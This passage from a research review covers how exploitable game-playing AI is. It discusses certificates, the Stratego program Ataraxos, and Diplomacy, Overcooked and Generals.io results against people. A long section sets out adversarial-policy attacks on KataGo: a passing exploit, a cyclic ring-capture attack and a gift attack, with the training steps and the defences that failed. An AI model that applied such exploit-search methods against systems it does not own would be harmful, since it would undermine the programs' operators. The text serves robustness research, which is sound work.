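- **A response function** is a neural network that takes the current strategies as input and returns a reply for each player. It can store different replies to different strategies.
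- **A response ensemble** keeps several replies per player, ten in the experiments, and uses the best one to improve the strategies. All the replies continue to learn, with more weight on the better ones.

This approach requires much more access than the poker and search methods. The response function takes the strategy's action probabilities or network weights as input, and both versions require calculating or estimating how small changes to the strategy affect its payoff. The approach therefore suits developers training their own programs better than outsiders testing a finished one.

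Martin and Sandholm ran 64 trials per game and found that both versions approached equilibrium faster than earlier gradient methods in Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors. In Shapley's variation on rock-paper-scissors, where fictitious play does not converge, both versions converged while the other methods diverged. Most of the games were small enough to compute true best responses. In two-player Kuhn poker, for example, each player's strategy can be described with only 12 numbers.

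In larger games, a strategy could learn to beat the particular replies in its ensemble and still be exploitable by others. If the ensemble in rock-paper-scissors contained only rock and paper, the strategy with the lowest estimated exploitability would play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. Rock and paper each lose ⅓ to it on average, but scissors wins ⅔, so its true exploitability is ⅔. Replies that keep learning would probably find scissors, but in a large game they could miss a rarer weakness. A low estimate at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of low exploitability until a new opponent, trained separately against the finished strategy, has also failed to exploit it.

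### When a failed search is informative

A failed search is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak victim. One simple check is whether the opponent it found at least breaks even, as a copy of the victim would over the two seats. If the opponent does worse, the search has not found a best response. Local best response failed this check when it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand.

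*NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a method for training programs in hidden-information games, includes a similar check. For each victim, the study trained ten opponents differing only in random seed and reported the largest winnings. Each opponent trained for 3,000 steps, a tenth as long as the longest-trained victim. The study argues that this is enough because training against a fixed opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium. No result in its main comparison failed the check, but passing it shows only that the search did not fail in the most obvious way.

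Running more seeds helps if success depends on luck. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a weakness, there is an 11% chance that ten independent runs all miss it. But if the method cannot learn to reach the relevant situations, every seed will fail, and trying different methods, starting points and training rewards is more useful than repeating runs. For chess, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the opponent's network on games the victim plays against itself, so that the opponent does not start from random play.

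Planting a known weakness gives a more direct test. A developer could train copies of the victim to make a particular mistake in rare positions, then run the same search on each copy without any hint about where to look. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the original has such a weakness. If the search finds 90% of the planted weaknesses but nothing in the original, that chance falls to 9%. If it finds only 20% of the planted ones, the chance is still 44%. These figures assume that natural weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may well be harder.

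Timbers and colleagues also propose measuring strength by how hard it is to learn an exploit. They point out that a chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. However, an opponent needs more training to learn to beat the first program. In their Go experiment, the opponent took significantly longer to learn its exploit when the victim searched more before each move.

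This measure depends on the search method as well as the victim. Training the opponent in the Go and chess experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day, whereas local best response found large weaknesses in poker programs without any training. The measure also covers only the effort of first finding an exploit, which other players may then be able to copy with almost no effort.

### Upper bounds and certificates

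To show that a program is safe, a developer needs an upper bound on exploitability. In two-player zero-sum games, one such bound comes from regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout training. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies of the two players, and v the average payoff to the first player during training. The regrets are then

first player: max u(x′, ȳ) − v
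second player: v − min u(x̄, y′)

Adding the two cancels v and gives exactly twice the exploitability of the average strategies. For example, suppose both players choose rock in one round and paper in the next. They tie twice, but always choosing paper would have earned each of them ½ per round. Their regrets add up to 1, so the average strategy has exploitability ½.

*When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) extends this idea to games that are not zero-sum, where the payoffs don't cancel and the bound needs correction terms. Its certificate uses records that equilibrium-finding algorithms such as CFR+ already keep, so it requires no separate best response. Li and Huang ran 16 algorithms on each of 64 variants of Leduc poker and used the certificate to pick the best result. In 57 variants, no player could gain more than 0.00001 by switching strategy, and the certificate confirmed all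 57. But the computation needed for each check grows in proportion to the number of ways the game can end, so the certificate is as impractical in Go as an exact best response.

*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much the gain available to any player can increase when a program recalculates part of a strategy during play. In a test with 162 changes, the bound flagged all 19 that raised this gain by more than 0.02. Computing the bound was slower than an efficient exact calculation in every case, but it requires examining only the part of the game that changed and the ways into it, which could matter in larger games. However, a bound on the increase is of limited use if the exploitability of the original strategy is unknown.

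Some certificates bound only within-population exploitability. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) derives one for network defence, where every entry in the payoff table requires many runs of a simulator. The certificate gives more weight to errors in payoffs against strategies the opponent uses often. In three artificial games, its bounds were four to six times tighter than the standard bound based on the largest error. But it covers only attackers and defenders already in the population, so it gives no guarantee against a new kind of attack.

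*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) acknowledges that its exact certificates of whole-game exploitability still require a game small enough to solve and a best-response pass through the full tree. It leaves full-scale poker to future work.

### Testing a program for Stratego

Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, illustrates what evidence is available when a game is too large for a certificate. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained by self-play that also searches before each move. Approximate best response requires an exact list of hidden states, which is infeasible in Stratego because the pieces can start in more than 10³³ arrangements.

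Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, so he could reuse any weakness he found, and paid him a bonus for each win or draw. The match was therefore partly a search for exploits by an expert with time to prepare between games. But 20 games are very few for finding a rare weakness, and the margin of defeat, narrow or heavy, would not show how the program performs in the worst case.

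A trained opponent could play many more games, but Ataraxos's search makes each game slow to compute. During training, an average game lasted about 1,300 moves, half of them by each side. At 1.26 seconds per move on one H100 graphics processor, Ataraxos would need about 13 minutes to play its side of such a game. The computing time used to train its playing networks would be enough for roughly 12,000 of these games, compared with the 163 million it played in training.

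In small games, researchers can measure exactly how exploitable this kind of search is. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) applied several search methods, including a slightly modified version of the one in Ataraxos, at every decision in a game and combined the results into a complete strategy. In Leduc poker and Goofspiel, one method designed to be safe slightly increased the exploitability of strong starting strategies. Its safety guarantee holds only if the search runs long enough to converge, which it did not do in these tests. Even with a theoretical guarantee, the program therefore still needs to be tested as it actually runs.

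For Stratego, a test that requires less compute would be to train an opponent against Ataraxos without search, which takes only about 0.004 seconds per move, and then play that opponent against the full program. Any wins over the full program would still give a valid lower bound on its exploitability, even though the opponent had trained against a weaker version.

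## Superhuman Go programs beaten by trained opponents and by amateurs

Researchers have trained opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in almost every game, even though a novice can beat these opponents. This is the best-documented case of a very strong player losing to a strategy unlike those it faced in training. People have since learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

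### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with search, much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat it:

1. The attacker starts with random network weights and plays against KataGo.
2. As in approximate best response, the attacker searches ahead and uses KataGo's own network to predict the replies.
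3. The attacker learns only from its own turns, so that it does not come to imitate KataGo.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a harder KataGo. The opponents are first later and later versions from KataGo's training, then versions that search more.

The weak early versions give an untrained attacker some wins to learn from, which the failed chess attack in the previous section lacked. The attacker can only place stones or pass, like any player, but it can also query KataGo's network on any position. It cannot read the network's weights.

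### An attack that depends on the scoring rules

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attack relied on the same kind of scoring as Timbers and colleagues' attack on their copy of AlphaZero. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. When both sides passed to end the game, the computer scoring left those stones on the board, so KataGo scored no points for the areas around them.

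Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo trained under this kind of scoring, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. KataGo therefore did lose under the rules it was set to use.

A simple patch stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory that was already safe. The attacker lost all 1,000 test games against the patched KataGo, which remained about as strong as the original. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a weakness unrelated to passing.

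### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The cyclic attack captures a very large group in this way:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
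3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often changes that estimate only one move before the capture.

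The closed ring appears to be essential. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained in a 2023 comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the program handles similar positions well if the surrounding group does not link back to itself. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network could learn to count liberties by passing information along a group. In a ring, that information can return to where it started, so a simple count may include the same liberties twice. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

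Training the cyclic attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The table shows the attacker's results against the unpatched KataGo. "Visits" are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The attacker used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
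| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. If the attacker played both colours equally often, its 97.3% win rate at that setting means KataGo's exploitability is 0.95 or more, where 1 means losing every game. More search lowers the attacker's win rate, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The attacker played only 50 games at that higher setting, so its true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, and it probably still wins more than half.

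### A cycle of KataGo, its attacker and a novice

Both attackers play Go badly. *Human games*, a collection of the project's game records, includes four games between the two attackers and Tony Wang, a novice and one of the study's authors. Wang beat the cyclic attacker by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the passing attacker by more than 250 points each time. Four games is a small sample, and the attackers were at a disadvantage because they predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. But the public could also play the cyclic attacker on a Go server for a month, and other novices beat it too.

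KataGo is stronger than any human in normal play. In 2026 it played an official match against Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal.

These results form a nontransitive cycle: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker. If KataGo always beats the novice, the novice always beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo in 97.3% of games, the equilibrium of the meta-game is to play KataGo 34% of the time, the attacker 34% and the novice 32%. Without the attacker, the equilibrium would be to play KataGo every time, and its exploitability within the population would be 0.

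An attack that worked against the latest version of KataGo also worked against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier version. A developer who kept that early version in a population would have had no reason to value it before the attacker appeared, because the later versions were stronger in every other way.

### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic attacker, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but these low win rates do not show that the programs lack the weakness. A comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explains that Go programs misjudge the same final positions but tend to play different moves on the way there. The attacker had learned fixed sequences for setting up the ring,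 which failed when the replies were unfamiliar.

A person can adapt the plan more easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, learned the attack from the attacker's games and then played without computer assistance. On a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program and the strongest one available there at the time. Pelrine also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the program had enough points left to win. Pelrine won another game after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

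Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits, and beat Leela Zero and KataGo when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. These players had no access to the programs' networks during the games, but they knew in advance what to aim for. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their program found it.

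### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-built positions with a cyclic attack in progress. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of games against the original attacker even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and its win rate against the new version rose to 47% at 4,096 visits.

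Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. In every case, they trained new attackers against the defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
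| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from earlier attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on hand-built positions made the attack harder but did not stop it. By the time of these tests, a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from such positions. *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the project, reports that the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version dropped from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data in February 2024, but another cyclic attacker still beat the May version.

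The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had treated as dead survives. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing as training the KataGo version it beat.

To test whether convolutional networks caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic attacker, and even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

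This is evidence that Wu's explanation is wrong or incomplete. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn how to judge a ring. But they trained only one fairly small transformer and do not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem.

Architecture may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the cyclic attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 games from the original study. That test measured resistance to a known attack, and the defences above also did well until someone trained a new attack.

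### Iterated training as a small population method

The nine rounds of attack and defence most resemble the population methods in earlier sections. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the attacker and the rest against itself. Games from previous rounds stayed in its training data, so it kept its defences against older attackers.

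In PSRO terms, attacker training is the oracle and the accumulated attackers are the population. The method is much simpler than PSRO, however, because it has only one line of attackers and doesn't use a meta-game to weight them.

With enough search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the nine attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that did not descend from any of the nine, using less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. This attacker won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

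With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, the new attacker averaged 0.62 per game, while the old ones averaged at most about −0.9. The conditional bound from earlier assumes that an outsider does at most d better than some mixture of the population. Here d must be at least 1.5, and the largest possible value is 2, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

The nine attackers covered so little because each was developed from the previous one. Their attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person sees these differences as minor and defends against all the attacks in much the same way, but KataGo's network did not generalise smoothly from one to the next. The separate attacker also used a ring, so training against the nine did not cover even the one kind of attack they all used. Whether a set of opponents is diverse enough depends on how much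 the learner can generalise from each of them, which can't be measured by counting the opponents or judging how varied they look to a person.

The experiment leaves open whether larger populations would work. The defence made attacks harder, since the separate attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended KataGo. Attacker training also used 18 times as much computing as the defence, which limited the number of rounds. Tseng and colleagues propose finding ways to train many varied attackers with less computing, and suggest that PSRO might discover cyclic attacks by itself, but they did not test it.

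### Mistakes or unavoidable cycles?

Because Go has no hidden information, it has a flawless deterministic strategy, which is not part of any cycle of strategies that beat one another. KataGo loses only because it falls short of that strategy. Making it safe therefore requires correcting its evaluation of certain positions, not mixing several strategies. A population would be useful mainly for finding those positions.

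But nobody knows the perfect strategy for Go, so every actual player only approximates it, and cycles among approximations can be just as damaging. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the claim by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The spinning-top hypothesis puts strategies with few weaknesses near the narrow tip, and the attack shows that KataGo is not one of them. The attack does refute the assumption that a program belongs near the tip because it beats every human and every earlier program.

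Another objection is that few opponents can query a program's network millions of times while the program stays fixed. Without that access, the cyclic attack might have stayed unknown for much longer. But Pelrine's wins show that once one person with a copy of an open program has found a weakness, others can use it against closed programs without such access. A program that learned from its losses would be a harder target, but none of these experiments tested one.

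### KataGo's defences in 2026

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, an improvement that came from the hand-built positions. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with different numbers of liberties, nearby fights and other groups in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover. The network will therefore still misjudge some combinations. People also misjudge looped groups at first, he says, but usually understand them quickly once someone explains the idea.

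KataGo's first official release with transformer support came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began switching to transformer networks in late August. KataGo's training site lists one of them as its strongest network and describes the new models as stronger and more efficient, but gives no results against cyclic attacks. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained suggests that the switch may not remove the weakness, although that network was much weaker and was not trained on hand-built positions.

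The site's ratings cannot settle the question because they are based on more than two million games played only between KataGo networks. Answering it would require training a new attacker against the current transformer network, as Wang and colleagues did against the 2022 version.

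## From the training population to human opponents

A program's next opponent is often a person, and no person was in its training population. To conclude that people will also find the program hard to beat, a developer needs four premises:

1. The program is hard to beat within its population.
2. The population covers what matters in the game.
3. People play strategies of the same game.
4. The game has two players with opposed interests.

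If all four hold, people cannot beat the program by much on average. This follows only if "covers what matters" means that no strategy outside the population does much better against the program than the population's members do.

### Covering the game or covering people

Matches within a training population can show that a program is hard for the other members to beat, but not that the population covers the game's possible strategies. KataGo, for example, learned to resist nine attackers and then lost to another that was trained separately.

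A bound on exploitability in the whole game would replace the first two premises, because it applies to human opponents without requiring a model of how they play. If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, an exploitability of 0.05 means that no opponent who plays both seats equally often can win more than 52.5% of games on average.

A within-population result applies to human opponents only if their play lies in the policy hull or earns about as much against the program as some policy in the hull. In the earlier example, the population is rock and paper, and the program always plays paper. A person who plays each move a third of the time breaks even on average, and a person who plays scissors 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each wins an average of 0.1 per game. The program looks fairly safe against both, but not against a person who always plays scissors.

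Developers can record people's games to measure how close their play comes to the hull. The result applies only to people who play like those recorded, and people may change how they play once they know the program.

### Rules, speed and interface

Even an exact bound is of little use if people play a different game from the one it was calculated for. A small difference in the rules can be enough to make the bound unhelpful, as the attacks that relied on computer scoring in Go showed.

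Straka and colleagues checked for such differences in Generals.io, in which players spread armies across a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. They replayed 10,000 ranked games in their training simulator, and after every turn each cell of the board matched the website's own game engine. The check does not cover extra map features such as tunnels, because the sample left out the two weekends on which the site ran them.

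A turn in Generals.io lasts half a second. The program needs about 0.03 seconds to choose a move on a laptop, while a person may see a winning plan and still be too slow to carry it out. Slow reactions only reduce the strategies available to the opponent, so an exploitability bound that assumes no such delay still holds. But the bound may no longer hold if the program has less time to search in a live match than it had in testing, because it then plays a different strategy from the one tested.

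People may also have more information than the simulated opponents had. In the cooking study described below, each program's input covered only the area around its own character, while people saw the whole kitchen. In a competitive game, a bound for opponents with such a restricted view would not cover a person who sees more, because that person can react to things those opponents could not observe.

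### People who learn and share what they find

Unlike an exploitability bound, past results don't limit how much an agent can lose to people who learn. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper roughly breaks even against a person who mixes all three moves evenly, until they notice the pattern and start winning every game with scissors.

One player's discovery of a weakness can also change everyone else's results. Suppose an ordinary player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a program's weakness in any game. The chance that nobody finds it in 1,000 games is 37%. Once one player finds and explains it, others can aim for it from the first move, as happened with the cyclic attack in Go.

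A developer can respond by retraining the program after each discovery. The new version then needs its own bound, because the old bound applied only to the strategy before retraining.

### Shared interests and extra players

Low exploitability protects a player only if the game has two players and one side's gain is the other's loss. A simple driving game shows what can happen when the players want the same thing. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver keeps to the left or the right, as seen from the driver's own seat. The cars pass safely if both drivers make the same choice, and crash if they do not. Both drivers always receive the same payoff:

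| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | +1 | −1 |
| **Keep right** | −1 | +1 |

In such a game, exploitability has to be defined as the average, across players, of what each could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. The earlier formula, with one maximum and one minimum, gives the same number only when the players' payoffs are opposed.

Suppose every driver in the population always keeps left. Each earns 1, and a driver who switched to the right would earn −1. Nobody gains by switching, so exploitability is 0, both within the population and in the whole game. If one of these drivers moves to a country where everyone keeps right, and still keeps left, they will crash and earn −1 every time they meet another driver.

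In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, and the program gains whatever the opponent loses. In the driving game, however, the program and its partner each lose 2 if the partner changes sides.

Training with more partners can help. Suppose half of the training partners always keep left, half always keep right, and each pair of drivers meets ten times. A program can start on the left and then copy its partner's last move. It earns 10 in total with a left-hand partner and 8 with a right-hand partner, an average of 0.9 per meeting.

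That program can still fail with a partner who adapts. If the partner follows the same rule but starts on the right, both drivers switch sides after every meeting and crash all ten times. None of the training partners changed sides, so training never covered the case where both drivers try to adjust. People do adjust, so a population of fixed partners leaves out an important part of how they behave.

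With more than two players, opposed interests are not enough for low exploitability to guarantee results against new opponents. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. A population in which everyone always plays heads has exploitability 0, because a player who switched to tails would lose 2. But a heads player who joins two tails players loses 2 in every game, the worst possible result. Choosing at random doesn't restore the guarantee, since a random player who faces two tails players loses 1 per game on average.

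### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, and they all give their orders at the same time. Players often have to help one another for a while, because one unit can support another's attack. The support counts only if it exactly matches the attacking player's order.

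*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, October 2021) presented DORA, the first program to learn seven-player Diplomacy without human data. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in one turn, so DORA considers a short list of actions in each position. It uses a double-oracle step to look for better actions to add, then plays an approximate equilibrium over the list.

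Tests of DORA placed one copy of a program at a table with six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, the single program would score 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-start" program used much the same training method as DORA but began with networks trained on human games.

| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
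|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average against six human-like programs, but a lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six copies of DORA. General weakness would not explain both results. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run settled near its own equilibrium, with its own conventions about who supports whom and where. The last two rows are the most direct evidence for this, because the two runs used the same method with different random seeds.

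The seven-player tests did not include people, so SearchBot stands in for them. The study also did not measure exploitability in the seven-player game, so it does not establish that DORA was close to an equilibrium. It does show that a program can dominate when playing among copies of itself but perform below average against different opponents.

Later work used human data again. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises a program's search for moving away from a policy that imitates people. This kind of search predicted human moves at least as well as imitation alone, and it played much better. The paper also extends the approach to reinforcement learning. The penalty addresses the problem in the driving game by keeping the program close to conventions that people already follow, but it requires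 a collection of human games.

### Cooperation in Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as they can. Researchers use a simplified version in which both players receive the same reward for each soup. One of its kitchens closely resembles the driving game. The cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they walk in opposite directions.

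*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this version as a test. Programs trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but far worse when paired with a "human proxy", a program trained to imitate people.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to solve this with a varied population. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

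1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play, each with a different random seed.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained network, one that earns about half of the final reward, and the final one.
3. Freeze all 96 versions, and train a new program to cooperate with partners drawn at random from them.

The different seeds supply different conventions, and the early versions supply different levels of skill. To see how much the early versions contributed, Strouse and colleagues also trained a program with the final versions only. The table gives the average number of deliveries per game over five kitchens:

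| Test partner | All three versions in training | Final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play programs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained programs | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding different network designs to the full population did not improve results. Increasing the number of partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the human proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8. Weak partners were therefore the most useful kind of variety in this experiment. A strategy that loses to everything adds nothing to an equilibrium in a competitive game, but a program in a cooperative game may have to work with a beginner, so it benefits from having trained with one.

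In the study's main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a series of programs. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play program than with any of the three alternatives: a program trained by self-play, one from a population that trained together, and one trained with an imitation of people (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it as a partner, although the preference over the imitation-trained program was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant noticed that some of the other partners "seemed to get 'stuck'" until the participant moved aside.

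The imitation-trained program was a fairly weak competitor. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of the data to build its training partner. The comparison shows that training with a varied population can work better than training with a partner built from a little human data, but more human games might have changed the result.

Several studies have since built on this work. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people follow several conventions in Overcooked. Its program, trained with partners chosen to have different conventions, slightly outscored an expert human partner (p = 0.045). In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with programs trained in various ways. The program whose training partners were suboptimal in many different ways scored higher and collided with people less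 often.

A program trained by any of these methods can still depend on the kitchen it trained in. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained both the partners and the final program on many computer-generated kitchens. In November 2026 they reported a test with 73 people in two standard kitchens. Their program scored higher than those trained with Fictitious Co-Play and four other methods, even though it had never trained in those kitchens and most of the others had. In 100 further kitchens that were new to every program, the methods that train in a single kitchen failed, however varied their training partners had been.

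They also tested a simpler game in which two players must meet at the same goal. A program that had trained in many layouts, but only with itself, did well with familiar partners in new layouts. With new partners, its score dropped to about half that of a program trained with varied partners. A training population can therefore cover differences in layout well but leave out differences between partners.

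None of these results is a worst-case guarantee, and in some kitchens such a guarantee is impossible. One of the five standard kitchens separates the cooks, so one can only pass ingredients and dishes and the other can only cook and deliver. If the partner does nothing, the team delivers no soup, no matter how good the program is.

### What a match record can show

Most evidence about how programs perform against people comes from match records, which give different information from an exploitability bound. Suppose a program plays 1,000 games against people and loses none. If its chance of losing were p in every game, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the record puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the loss rate, with 95% confidence. For n games without a loss, the bound is roughly 3/n.

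The calculation assumes that the games are independent and that future opponents come from the same source as past ones. If the 1,000 games were against ordinary visitors to a website, the bound covers such visitors but not an expert who has spent a month looking for a weakness, or the same visitors after the expert has published that weakness. An exploitability bound would cover all of these opponents.

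Rudolph and colleagues call match results an unsatisfactory way to compare training methods, because cycles make relative strength hard to interpret and researchers have no common set of opponents. They note that in complex games, agents with low exploitability usually win reliably. But an agent that wins reliably may still be highly exploitable, as a two-player version of Diplomacy shows.

In this version, France plays Austria on the full map, and the game is zero-sum, so exploitability has its usual meaning. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate DORA program for it and invited several of the best human players to play against it. The players could practise against the program as much as they liked beforehand. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria, which by the formula above is still compatible with a true win rate of 79%.

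They then kept DORA fixed and trained opponents to beat it:

| Opponent | Win rate against DORA | Win rate when DORA searched for extra moves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.0% | Not tested |
| DORA's own method, adapted to exploit | 90.5% | 85.8% |

DORA's exploitability without the extra search was at least 0.81 if the strongest of these opponents played both countries equally often. An exploitability of 1 would mean losing every game. The human players also had interests opposed to DORA's, played the same game and had time to prepare, but they did not find the weaknesses that the trained opponent found. Their losses showed that DORA was stronger than they were, but its worst-case result was still very poor.

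### Generals.io against its strongest players

The 2026 Generals.io program, which trained by plain self-play without a league, has one of the most detailed public records of play against people. Straka and colleagues put one fixed version on the site's public ladder for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

The table shows its results against people and against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program. The records against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, the two strongest human players, include some games after the two months ended. The last column is a 95% lower bound on the true win rate:

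| Opponent | Won–lost | Win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 877–192 | 82% | 79% |
| People with a rating of 100 or more | 110–48 | 70% | 63% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 74% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64% | 51% |
| Human.exe | 13–0 | 100% | 79% |

These bounds also assume that the games are independent, which is doubtful when the same person plays the same program hundreds of times. Two opponents account for a third of the rated games in the two months, so the overall win rate depends heavily on them.

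Repeated play makes the record more informative about people who learn. Mithraaaa played 256 games against an unchanging program. According to Straka's own account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), both top players knew it was a bot. The program won 12 and lost 3 of the 15 games they played after the two months. There is no sign that either had found a reliable way to win, but 15 games are too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

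A few other players did better, with one losing by only 12 games to 9 and another by 6 to 4. But among 24 opponents who each played at least ten games, luck alone would probably produce one or two results that close.

The published work does not include an opponent trained to beat the program, or any other estimate of its exploitability. The results against humans don't raise the lower bound on exploitability, because none of the strongest players did as well as a copy of the program, which would break even against it.

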